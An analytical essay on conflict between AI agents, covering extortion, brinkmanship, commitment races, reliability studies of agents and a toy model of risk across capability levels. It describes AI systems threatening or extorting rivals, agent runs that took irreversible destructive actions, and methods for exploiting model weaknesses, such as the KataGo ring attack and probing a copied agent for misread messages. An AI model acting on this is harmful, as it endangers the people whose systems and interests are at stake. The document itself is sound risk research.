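Extortion is an attempt to gain a concession by threatening harm that one would not otherwise do. Suppose A can break into B's computer systems and do damage worth 50, at a cost to itself of 5. It demands 30 to leave them alone. B would rather pay 30 than lose 50. But if B refuses, A gains nothing by spending 5 on an attack, so B may not believe the threat. Besides the power to do harm, A therefore needs a way to make the threat credible and a good enough model of B to know whether B is likely to pay.

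If A commits to attacking if B refuses, A gains 30 when B pays and loses 5 when B does not. The threat is worth making if the chance that B pays is more than one in seven. So extortion can be profitable even if most victims refuse and suffer the damage.

Successful extortion is not a conflict under the definition Clifton uses, because B's loss is A's gain. Conflict occurs when B refuses and A attacks, which leaves both worse off than if A had never made the threat. An extortionist whose victims always gave in would cause no conflict, so counting conflicts would miss much of the harm.

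Clifton warns that more credible commitments could encourage actors to make more threats and so increase total losses from conflict. For instance, suppose we change the example so that four victims in five will pay 30 if they expect to lose more by refusing, and the fifth never pays.

- If A carries out its threats half the time, refusing costs a victim 25 on average. Nobody pays, so A doesn't bother to make threats.
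- If A carries out 70 percent of its threats, refusing costs 35 on average. Four victims in five now pay, and A earns about 23 per threat. But in 14 percent of cases (0.2 × 0.7), A attacks a victim that would never have paid.

Making A's threats more believable has led to attacks where there were none before. Clifton says internal modelling at his research organisation, the Center on Long-Term Risk, also found that greater credibility can increase losses. If A had a better model of its victims, it would attack less often, because it could recognise those that never pay and leave them alone. The victims who do pay would be no better off.

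Hammond and colleagues expect extortion to become cheaper to carry out and more widespread if AI systems improve faster at attacking computer systems than at defending them. They also note that an extortionist needs victims to believe its promises. For example, people are more likely to pay a ransom for their data if the hacker can commit to giving it back.

The classic defence is to commit to ignoring threats. If A knows that B will never give in, A can only lose 5 by threatening it. An extortionist that models its victims well would not make the threat, so greater capability could make this defence more effective. But Kokotajlo points out that the victim has to commit first, which starts another race. If A has already bound itself to attack and B has bound itself to refuse, both lose. B also has to distinguish extortion from a tough but ordinary demand, and the two AGIs in Kokotajlo's example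 go to war because they disagree about which demands count as extortion.

Clifton discusses surrogate goals as a way to limit the damage. Developers would design an AI system to respond to a threat of something harmless, such as simulating clouds, just as it would to a threat against what its overseer values. An extortionist could then threaten to simulate clouds, and nobody would be hurt if it carried out the threat.

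Among the reasons Kokotajlo gives for expecting more extortion from AI systems than in human society, where threats and costly fights are fairly rare, are that AI systems can make more devastating commitments and that some may be harder to retaliate against. They may also care less about their reputations, since a severe enough threat can outweigh the worry that giving in will attract more bullies. He adds that people do use brutal threats, especially where there is no authority to stop them. How much reputation would restrain AI agents is uncertain. DiGiovanni's bargaining model does not explicitly include reputation, because only two agents interact at a time. Hammond and colleagues suggest giving AI agents unique identifiers so that others can track their behavior. This would help victims become known for refusing threats, but an extortionist could also become known for carrying them out.

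### Brinkmanship

Some threats are too destructive to be believable. If A threatens a war that would ruin both sides, B can reply that A would never start it. The economist Thomas Schelling proposed threatening a risk of disaster instead of certain disaster. A does something that makes disaster slightly more likely, and B can respond in the same way, until one of them gives in. The political scientist Robert Powell later analysed such contests, known as brinkmanship, with formal models. Hammond and colleagues mention brinkmanship only briefly, as something that credible threats could encourage.

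In a simplified version, suppose A has 20 at stake, and a disaster would leave it 200 worse off than winning. A 5 percent risk of disaster means an average loss of 10, which A will accept to win 20. Once the risk passes 10 percent, the expected loss is more than 20 and A gives way. If B has 40 at stake and would lose as much in a disaster, it will hold out until the risk reaches 20 percent.

If both sides knew these numbers, A would give way immediately, because B can outlast it. But if neither knows what the other has at stake, both may keep raising the risk until it reaches 10 percent and A backs down. Up to one such contest in ten would end in disaster, even though both sides knew the risk and neither went further than it meant to. Proof of what each side has at stake would therefore help, as proof of B's costs would have in the first example, but a side with little at stake would again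 have a reason to hide that.

Greater power to do harm makes disasters less likely but worse. If A stood to lose 2,000 in a disaster instead of 200, it would give way at a risk of 1 percent instead of 10 percent. Disasters would be a tenth as common and ten times as damaging, so the average loss at the point where A gives way would still be 20.

The calculation assumes that both sides know how high the risk is and remain free to stop. Misjudging the risk would add another danger. Agents with greater power to commit might give up their freedom to stop, since an agent that has visibly bound itself never to back down can make its rival give way at once. If each agent binds itself before learning that the other has done so, neither can stop the risk from rising.

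## The view that accidents persist however capable systems become

A system can improve on average and still occasionally fail in ways that nobody predicts, and its owners may respond to the improvement by giving it harder and riskier work. If so, error-driven conflict will persist however well AI systems learn to bargain. The optimistic forecast and the forecast of deliberate conflict both assume instead that capable systems will make few mistakes.

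Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Hot Mess of AI* whether very capable models will fail by consistently pursuing a goal that nobody intended, or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. Based on their results, they expect AI systems to sometimes cause the equivalent of industrial accidents. In an example from their blog post, an AI system means to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down. They do not study conflict between agents, so applying their argument to conflict is an inference.

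### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A bathroom scale can be wrong in two ways. If it always shows two kilograms too much, its error is consistent, which statisticians call bias. If it shows a different weight every time the same person steps on it, the error comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues apply this distinction to a model that answers the same question many times. Bias measures how far its average answer lies from the right one, and variance measures how widely the separate answers scatter around that average. The two add up to the total error:

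error = bias² + variance

The paper's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

The share of a model's error that comes from variance can rise even as the model becomes more consistent. If an old model has an error of 0.40, half of it variance, and a new model has an error of 0.10, four-fifths of it variance, the share rises from 50% to 80% while the variance itself falls from 0.20 to 0.08.

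- The old model's variance is 0.20, and its error-incoherence is 50 percent.
- The new model's variance is 0.08, and its error-incoherence is 80 percent.

The new model is more incoherent by this measure, but its variance is less than half the old model's. Variance makes up a larger share of the error only because squared bias has fallen faster, from 0.20 to 0.02. The variance of 0.08 indicates how often the new model will behave erratically, while the 80 percent share indicates what its failures will look like when they happen.

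Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models made at least 30 attempts at each question from GPQA (science), MMLU (general knowledge), SWE-bench (repairing real software) and a set of safety tests. In a safety test question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt, though the researchers chose this example because it was among the most erratic.

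Their clearest result is that the longer a model reasons, or the more actions it takes, the larger the share of its error that comes from variance. Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain this. To check, the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer attempts were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate. Another explanation still fits the data. Long reasoning can make more of the available answers look plausible than short reasoning can, and this may be due to the questions rather than the models.

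The effect of model size was less uniform. The researchers sorted the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. On easy questions, larger models' errors were less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. In a separate test, they trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased, which suggests that the networks learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

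Larger reasoning budgets slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers worked better. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, so an average of ten had a tenth of the variance. The trading agent in the bond sale could judge a burst of small orders ten times and act on the average, which would catch a random misreading but not one that it makes every time. Hägele and colleagues point out that averaging is impractical for a series of actions in the world, because an agent usually can't reset the situation and try again.

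### What the measure leaves out

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the forum user RobertM objects that the word "incoherence" misleads readers. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent, though it could still steadily pursue goals its makers oppose, while a rock would count as extremely coherent. RobertM also thinks the results on model size lean the other way. For the Gemma3 models, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group.

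One of the researchers, replying for the team, agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In the current version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues call the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent" and describe the result on length as their most robust finding.

The formula for SWE-bench shows why the share of error due to variance is a poor measure of progress. If an agent's code passes a particular test in a fraction *p* of its attempts, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence, which is the variance divided by the error, therefore equals *p*. An agent that improves from a 60 percent pass rate to 90 percent becomes more "incoherent", even though its variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09. Across many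 tests, the share can also fall as the agent improves, if it repeats the few remaining failures every time. On longer coding tasks, errors became more common and the share due to variance still rose, so this arithmetic does not account for the result on length.

Variance is also different from accident. An agent that misreads every burst of small orders as a rush to sell has a consistent bias, yet the price collapse it helps cause is error-driven. In the joint venture, two agents that each bind themselves 40 percent of the time would act differently from one attempt to the next without making any mistake, and their clashes would be calculated. Hägele and colleagues could measure bias only because their tasks had right answers, which a negotiation usually lacks. Their models date from 2025, and none of the tasks was a contest with another agent. The experiments support the fairly narrow claim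 that making models larger may not be enough to remove erratic mistakes from long, difficult tasks.

### Are newer agents more reliable?

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured the reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used two benchmarks. In GAIA, agents browse the web and work with files, and in τ-bench they handle customers' requests to an airline. Each agent tried every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and asked the agents how confident they were.

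Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose much faster. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a problem. Most agents coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when someone rephrased the request. This sensitivity to phrasing would matter in a negotiation, where the other side chooses how to word its messages.

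Some results support the optimists. Newer models estimated more accurately how often they would succeed, and the most capable models from each developer broke the rules of the task least often. Most of the remaining violations were of low or moderate severity. An agent that knows it may be wrong can wait or ask before it retaliates. But it also needs to know which of its judgements are doubtful, and on GAIA that ability did not noticeably improve and got worse in some of the most recent models.

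The consistency score in this study needs to be interpreted as carefully as error-incoherence. For an agent that succeeds in a fraction *p* of its attempts at a task, the score is (2*p* − 1)². The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A model that goes from never succeeding to succeeding about half the time therefore gets a lower consistency score, even though it has become more capable.

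Accidents could also persist because people tend to give better agents harder tasks, and agents are least predictable on tasks they can do only some of the time. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) tested agents on progressively longer versions of the same kinds of task. In tasks where the agent acts in a physical or simulated space, the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini fell from 93 percent to 41, 26 and then 7 percent as the tasks got longer. Results varied most from run to run at the two intermediate lengths. Better agents would presumably do well at all of these lengths, but their owners could then assign them longer tasks.

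Stronger models may also fail more dramatically. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. In software engineering, the average score, which gives credit for partly finished work, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing it hardly changed. The strongest models had the most "meltdowns", in up to 19 percent of runs. The researchers identified a meltdown by a sudden jump in how disordered an agent's last few tool calls were. They attribute the high rate to the stronger models' more ambitious plans. A legitimate change of plan might cause the same jump, so the rate could overstate how often agents lost control.

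According to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), some agent runs that evaluators had scored as solved included irreversible, destructive actions. One such action could start a conflict between rivals, even if the agent went on to complete its task.

### The gap between 50 and 80 percent

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of the software tasks it completes half the time, and METR also estimates horizons for 80 percent success. If models were becoming reliable at all the tasks they can do, the two horizons would move closer together.

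In late 2025, models that could complete longer tasks half the time were not always better at completing them reliably. METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 percent success rate on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80 percent success rate on tasks of 32 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, METR's first estimates were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes.

A single pair of models is weak evidence because these estimates are so uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for the 50 percent horizon of the later Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) found that most reasonable alternatives to its statistical model lower the 50 percent horizons of recent AI systems and often raise the 80 percent horizons, which would narrow the gap between them. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation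 and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. An 80 percent horizon in that range is hard to estimate precisely, since a slightly better system could have a much longer one.

Even 80 percent is a low standard for an agent that controls something dangerous. Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR has no data for 95 or 99 percent. Those horizons could be much shorter. METR fits a logistic curve, in which the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task gets five times longer. Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 2 hours. Its odds then fall by a factor of four each time. If the same curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about three minutes or less.

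If all the horizons then doubled together, the 99 percent horizon would rise to about six minutes. Accidents on any given task would become rarer, but an owner who also doubled the length of the agent's tasks would see as many failures per task as before. So whether accidents persist depends partly on how quickly people hand over harder work, which no benchmark measures.

AI may progress more slowly on real work than on benchmarks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that OpenAI's time horizon on its own internal work, at 80 percent success, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon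 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, METR's staff considered none of the new evaluations that the models designed to be useful. Reading a rival's intentions is probably more like these tasks than like fixing code.

METR's original tasks are also very unlike a dispute. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph*, as METR itself does, that none of the tasks involved other autonomous agents and very few penalized mistakes. Crisis games in which researchers inject accidents resemble disputes more closely.

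### Opponents who look for weak points

Average reliability is a poor guide to how a system performs when an opponent can choose the situation. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial attacks and tested only natural variation and ordinary faults. The board game Go shows how much difference adversarial attacks can make.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to defeat the Go program KataGo. Amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It won mainly by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then capturing the ring. People could learn this method and beat KataGo without a computer's help.

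Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tried to repair the weakness in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). They trained KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, trained it repeatedly against new attackers, and tried a different type of neural network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat every defence, mostly with variations on the ring.

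Go should favour the defender, since the rules are fixed and KataGo already plays far better than its human opponents. But the attackers could practise against KataGo as often as they liked, which a real rival might not be able to do. An AI developer that keeps its model private and limits how often strangers can query it would be harder to attack this way.

An example with invented numbers shows why such practice matters. Suppose a bargaining agent badly misreads one in every 10,000 kinds of message. An honest counterpart will hardly ever send one of these. But a rival with a copy of the agent could test 1,000 kinds a day, find a bad one after about ten days on average, and then use it at every meeting. If developers made such misreadings ten times rarer, accidents with honest counterparts would fall by nine-tenths, but the rival would only need about a hundred days instead of ten.

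Exploiting a weakness does not always cause a conflict, because one side may simply gain what the other loses. But an outsider could profit by setting two agents against each other. In the bond sale, a third trader who had bet on a falling price could send a burst of fake orders to make the two sellers panic. The trader would have planned a collapse that neither seller would have chosen to risk.

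A hidden weakness can also leave no settlement both sides would accept. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, suppose A discovers a flaw in B's systems that raises A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. After costs, A now expects 80 from a fight and won't settle for less. B doesn't know about the flaw, so it still expects 30 and won't let A have more than 70. A could reveal the flaw to justify its demand, but B would then repair it, so A has a reason to keep quiet and attack.

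Such a conflict would be calculated, even though a defect in B's systems made it worth starting. The kind of conditional disclosure that DiGiovanni and Clifton propose might prevent it, if B could commit, before learning what the flaw was, to making a fair offer and not fixing the flaw until the deal was done. Without such disclosure, A has to act on its own estimate of how well the attack will work. B may have fixed the flaw in the meantime, and A can't check without revealing it.

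## The view that the middle stretch is the most dangerous

AI systems may be able to do serious harm before they are able to prevent a fight. A weak system has little to threaten with, and a very capable one might read its rivals accurately and prove that it will keep its promises. Under the fourth forecast, the total risk of conflict peaks between these stages, in the mixed regime, where systems can make serious threats but still make serious mistakes.

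This forecast is an inference from Clifton's remarks about the early days of AGI and the arguments that accidents will become rarer and deliberate gambles more common. No author discussed so far makes it in full. Clifton says only that early systems may not be much better than people at avoiding certain kinds of conflict, not that they would be more dangerous than the systems before and after them.

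### Power before transparency

Clifton gives two reasons to worry about a period in which several early AGIs develop side by side. One is that AGIs, or even the systems just before them, might be able to start destructive conflicts before they can design a successor or examine a rival's inner workings. They might also understand their own reasoning too poorly to see which conflicts it will lead them into. The optimistic forecast depends on these skills. Without them, an AGI would have much the same difficulty as a government in proving its strength or guaranteeing a promise.

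His other reason applies even to agents that know how to make themselves transparent. If the redesign is difficult and slow, an agent that attempts it may fall behind its rivals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two agents each decide whether to spend a year on it. If both do, they avoid a 20 percent chance of a fight in which each would lose 50, an average loss of 10 each. If only one does, the risk of a fight remains, and that agent also loses 15 to its rival.

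- If the other agent spends the year on transparency, an agent that does the same breaks even, and one that races ahead gains 5 on average (15 − 10).
- If the other agent races ahead, an agent that spends the year on transparency loses 25, and one that also races loses only 10.

Racing is better in both cases, so both agents race and each loses 10. They could avoid this by committing to spend the year on transparency, but agents that cannot yet inspect each other may be unable to make that commitment believable.

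The earlier examples of extortion and of a bargainer who gets better at reading its rival showed that partial progress could make things worse. Clifton does not describe the internal modelling behind his warning about credibility, so the case for it rests mainly on such examples.

### A model with three kinds of risk

Clifton offers no formula for how total risk changes with capability. The following model is only an illustration, and neither the formula nor the numbers come from any of the authors cited. Let *c* be capability, running from 0 to 1, and let risk be the expected damage from conflict per year on an arbitrary scale:

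risk = *a*(1 − *c*) + *bc*(1 − *c*) + *bkc*

The first term covers plain accidents such as the bond sale, which become rarer as systems improve. The second covers threats that go wrong by error. The power to threaten grows with *c* while the tendency to err shrinks, so this term is zero at both ends of the range and largest halfway. The third covers risk that at least one party knowingly accepts. It grows with the power to threaten, and *k* sets its size.

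With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 0.4 and *k* = 0.5, risk starts at 0.10, peaks at about 0.256 when *c* is 0.625, and ends at 0.20. At the peak, the two kinds of error together contribute 0.131 and deliberate risk-taking contributes 0.125. Deliberate risk-taking overtakes error slightly later, near *c* = 0.64. The hump is broad, since risk rises above its final level at *c* = 0.25 and stays above it until the end.

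Risk can peak in the middle even without deliberate risk-taking. When *k* is 0, risk rises before it falls if *b* is greater than *a*, meaning that threats add danger faster than better judgement removes it. With *k* at 0 and the same *a* and *b* as before, the peak is about 0.156, at *c* = 0.375. In general, risk rises at first if *b*(1 + *k*) is greater than *a*, and falls again before the end if *k* is less than 1 + *a*/*b*.

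Other values produce the other forecasts.

| Forecast | *a* | *b* | *k* | Risk at *c* = 0 | Highest risk | Risk at *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict fades | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 at *c* = 0 | 0 |
| Conflict becomes deliberate | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 0.60 at *c* = 1 | 0.60 |
| Accidents persist | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 at *c* = 0 | 0.20 |
| The middle is worst | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.256 at *c* = 0.625 | 0.20 |

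The original formula assumes that errors vanish at *c* = 1. In the row for persistent accidents they only halve, so 1 − *c* becomes 1 − *c*/2. The row for deliberate conflict requires a *k* above 1.25, which means that a deliberate gamble by a fully capable system would have to do more expected damage per threat than the blunders of a system that gets everything wrong. That is possible if planned attacks are much more destructive than accidental ones, but it is a strong assumption. A weaker forecast, in which deliberate conflict only becomes the larger share, holds for any *k* above 0 if errors vanish.

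The model also puts all abilities on one scale, which obscures the point Clifton stresses. If the power to threaten grows twice as fast and is complete at *c* = 0.5, while errors decline at the original pace, the peak rises from 0.256 to 0.45 with the same *a*, *b* and *k* as in the last row. If errors instead vanish by *c* = 0.5 and the power to threaten grows at its original pace, risk reaches only 0.15 at *c* = 0.25, drops to 0.10 and then climbs to 0.20 at the end. So whether the middle is the most dangerous stretch depends heavily on which ability develops first.

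### Safety nets that invite bolder demands

Agents could protect themselves against clashing commitments by agreeing on a fallback, as Clifton suggests. But a fallback that works only some of the time can increase conflict, because agents that expect it to work have less reason to be careful.

The joint venture shows how. Without a fallback, agents that can bind themselves to demanding 70 of 100 fail to agree 16 percent of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. Now suppose that when both have bound themselves, there is a probability *v* that they notice the clash in time and settle at 50 each. If *x* is the chance that the other agent has bound itself, an agent can expect:

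- 70(1 − *x*) + 50*vx* from binding itself
- 50(1 − *x*) + 30*x* from staying flexible

The two are equal when *x* = 0.4/(1 − *v*). Negotiations fail when both agents are bound and the fallback does not work, which has probability *x*²(1 − *v*), or 0.16/(1 − *v*). This rises with *v*, so a fallback that works 30 percent of the time raises the failure rate from 16 to about 23 percent. At *v* = 0.6, both agents always bind themselves and 40 percent of negotiations fail. Above that, the agents cannot become any bolder, so failures decline, but they drop below the original 16 percent only when *v* is above 0.84.

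The unreliable fallback is not a safe Pareto improvement, because it leaves the agents themselves worse off. At *v* = 0.6, each gets 30 on average, compared with 42 when there was no fallback. If they had not known about the fallback, they would have behaved as before, and only 6.4 percent of negotiations would have failed.

A less generous settlement does not solve the problem. If the fallback left each agent with 30 and wasted the other 40, complete failures would never rise much above 16 percent. But agents would still bind themselves more often as the fallback improved. Once the fallback worked every time, they would always clash and end up with 30 each.

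This calculation is for the symmetric equilibrium. The peaceful equilibrium in which only one agent binds itself exists until *v* exceeds 0.6. Above that, an agent expects more than 30 from a clash and has no reason to accept 30.

### How often a commitment has to hold

Economists disagree about whether unreliable commitments are more dangerous than reliable ones, but they agree more closely about very weak ones. In 2015 the Greek prime minister, Alexis Tsipras, announced "red lines" in debt negotiations and two months later signed a preliminary agreement that crossed almost all of them. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* uses this case to introduce a model in which attempts to commit rarely hold. The two sides open with slightly incompatible demands and then almost always compromise. Weak AI systems would therefore face little risk from incompatible commitments, though they might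 still have accidents.

*A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Crawford, 1982) studies commitments that are stronger but still uncertain. According to *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012), the two sides in Crawford's model announce their demands at the same time, and each then privately learns its penalty for backing down. In the simplest version, the penalty is either zero or greater than the value of the whole prize. *Bargaining with uncertain commitment* (Dutta, 2011) reports that peaceful equilibria typically exist if the large penalty is likely, but that some risk of disagreement is unavoidable if the large penalty is unlikely enough.

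In Dutta's own version of the model, which has slightly different payoffs, the dividing line is one half. To see why, suppose two sides are about to split 100 equally, and one considers asking for 60. Each has a 20 percent chance of finding that backing down would be worse than holding firm.

- In 4 percent of cases neither can back down, and both get nothing.
- In 16 percent only the bolder side is stuck, so it gets 60.
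- In another 16 percent only the other side is stuck, and the bolder side accepts 50.
- In the remaining 64 percent both back down and meet in the middle, which gives the bolder side 55.

Asking for 60 brings 52.8 on average, so the equal split is not stable. If the chance of being stuck were 80 percent instead, the same demand would bring only 19.8, because both sides would usually be stuck. In this model, then, uncertain commitments can tempt people to make bolder demands than they would if commitments were firm.

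Let *q* be the chance that a side is stuck. In one equilibrium that Dutta constructs, disagreement has probability *q*², which approaches 25 percent as *q* approaches one half. Above one half, the two sides could avoid disagreement. The middle stretch would then be the most dangerous, but only if the sides choose a peaceful equilibrium once one is available. Dutta also finds equilibria with disagreement at every *q* between 0 and 1, so two sides that choose badly would face a risk that keeps growing as *q* rises.

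In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, conflict keeps rising as commitments become more reliable, so the model fits the forecast of deliberate conflict better than the forecast that the middle stretch is the most dangerous. They had found in *Disagreement and Authority* (2007) that even perfectly reliable commitments do not eliminate conflict.

Dutta attributes the contrast to what happens after the demands clash. In Crawford's model, negotiators choose whether to back down once they know how much they would lose by doing so. In the 2008 model, each side is randomly forced either to stand firm or to give way. Dutta finds it odd that a side whose commitment has failed must give way, since it would still prefer to stand firm if it saw the other giving way. An AI agent that has rewritten its own code may have no choice about standing firm, as in the 2008 model. But if the rewrite fails, the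 agent will presumably look at the other side before it concedes, as in Crawford's model.

The number of parties also matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that when everyone has to agree, efficient equilibria exist only if commitments are likely enough to hold and the group is small enough. This finding resembles Crawford's result and suggests that a large group of moderately capable agents could have more trouble reaching an efficient agreement than a pair would.

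The danger can disappear when both sides can see what each would lose by backing down. In another of Dutta's models, this loss can take any value over a range, and both sides learn it almost exactly before they decide whether to concede. If the loss is the same for both, they no longer end in disagreement. A bolder demand leaves the other side with less to gain by conceding and so makes it more likely to stand firm, which makes bold demands self-defeating. Dutta gives the example of Anna Hazare's anti-corruption campaign in India. Polls and rallies made it plain that Hazare would lose more by backing down than the government would, and the government gave way. AI agents that are opaque to one another would lack this kind of evidence, which is another reason the order in which they gain abilities matters.

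### Misjudged risks and mistaken commitments

Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes how a party that threatens war has to weigh a larger concession against a greater risk of fighting. An agent in the mixed regime might fully understand this trade-off and still misjudge the odds of a fight. The danger is easiest to see in brinkmanship, where the contest is over how much risk of war each side will accept.

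Suppose two agents, like A in the earlier example, each plan to give way once the risk of disaster reaches 10 percent, but each agent's estimate is equally likely to be half or twice the true risk. An agent that underestimates the risk holds on until it is really 20 percent, and one that overestimates it gives way at 5 percent.

If the two agents make their errors independently, the more cautious one ends the contest. The risk reaches 20 percent only when both underestimate it, which happens a quarter of the time, and the average risk at the end is 8.75 percent, slightly lower than in a contest between two accurate agents. If the agents are instead copies of one model and make the same error, the risk reaches 20 percent half the time and the average rises to 12.5 percent. Poor judgement therefore does not always make brinkmanship more dangerous, but it does when both sides share the same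 blind spot.

Such a disaster still counts as calculated. But when both agents underestimate the risk, half of it is risk that neither meant to take and that better judgement would have removed.

The ability to make binding commitments can also turn a small error into a lasting one. Suppose an agent believes that a joint venture will earn 120 and binds itself to taking 70, which would leave its partner 50. The partner can get 40 elsewhere, so the agent sees no risk. But the venture will earn only 100, leaving the partner 30, which is not enough. A flexible agent would notice the mistake and ask for 60 or less, but the bound agent cannot lower its demand, so the venture fails although nobody chose to risk it.

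On this view, the danger comes from commitments that are seriously mistaken but still hold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early system makes a serious mistake in 30 percent of its commitments, but only 10 percent of its commitments hold. Then 3 percent of its commitments are both mistaken and hold. If a later system makes mistakes in 10 percent of its commitments and 80 percent hold, the figure rises to 8 percent. It falls to 1 percent for a very capable system whose commitments always hold but are mistaken only 1 percent of the time.

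Clifton is especially concerned that AI systems will lock in catastrophic commitments early, before they have thought enough about how to bargain. They might also start out bargaining badly because of what they learned from people. He mentions the "fixed-pie error", the human bias of assuming that whatever one side gains, the other loses. A system that infers people's preferences from their behavior might mistake this error for spite and then act spitefully on their behalf.

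How long a commitment lasts makes a large difference to whether bargaining is efficient. In *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, two negotiators take turns making offers, and their commitments expire after each round. They agree immediately, because a commitment can shift the terms for one round but does not bind anyone in the next. The paper predicts that inefficiency would return if commitments carried over into later rounds. An agent that could bind itself only for a day would have more chances to discover its mistakes than one that could bind itself for longer.

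### How long the stretch might last

Even if the middle stretch is the most dangerous, AI systems might pass through it quickly. In the three-part model, a steady climb from *c* = 0 to *c* = 1 over ten years produces total expected damage of about 2.2, and halving the time halves the damage. Developers might skip most of the middle if one generation of systems cannot threaten anyone and the next is already good at avoiding fights.

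The same arithmetic weakens the case for concentrating on the peak, because risk continues after systems reach full capability. At the final level of 0.20 a year, about eleven years would add as much damage as the whole ten-year climb. The peak is the worst time, but most of the total damage could still come afterwards.

Fast progress is also dangerous because rivals rarely advance at the same pace, and one may be tempted to attack before the other pulls ahead. In the earlier dispute over a prize worth 100, A has a 60 percent chance of winning a fight and expects 50 from it after costs. Suppose any settlement can be renegotiated next year, and only next year's terms matter.

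- If A's chance of winning slips to 50 percent by then, B will still concede up to 60 to avoid a fight, so A can afford to wait.
- If it falls to 30 percent, B will concede at most 40. A does better by fighting now.

A is tempted to fight once its chance of winning is going to fall by more than 20 percentage points, which corresponds to what the two sides together would lose by fighting. Slow progress gives them time to renegotiate in small steps, but a sudden leap may not. Faster progress therefore shortens the dangerous stretch but makes each year of it more dangerous. The model leaves this out because it treats risk as a function of capability alone.

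Practice might also shorten the stretch. The people in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment eventually lost almost no money when they could commit themselves, but only after several rounds against a series of strangers. AI agents could practise far more in simulation. This would help less if the real dispute differed greatly from the simulated ones, or if the agents had already bound themselves.

Weak systems will not disappear when strong ones arrive. Owners may keep old agents running because they are cheap or hard to replace. Suppose an old agent misreads its counterpart in 10 percent of meetings and a new one does so in 1 percent. If one agent in five is old and agents meet at random, 36 percent of meetings involve at least one old agent. At least one agent misreads the other in about 5.5 percent of all meetings, nearly three times the rate if every agent were new.

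Meetings between weak and strong agents could be worse than meetings between two agents of middling ability. In the three-part model, suppose that the more capable agent in a pair determines how serious a threat can be and the less capable one determines how likely the threat is to go wrong. The second term is then 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 for two agents at *c* = 0.5, and 0.4 × 1 × 1 = 0.4 for an agent at *c* = 1 paired with one at *c* = 0. If half of all agents are at each extreme, half of random meetings are mixed and the rest score 0, so the average is 0.2. That is twice the figure for a population entirely at *c* = 0.5, although average capability is the same.

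The risk of conflict depends on the weaker agent's errors and also on how the stronger agent adjusts its demands. Powell (1996), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power*, identifies two opposing effects when the parties are unequal. Bargaining may be less likely to break down when one side is weak, but the stronger side is also likely to demand more, and the weak side is more likely to reject a larger demand. Powell calls the net effect unclear.

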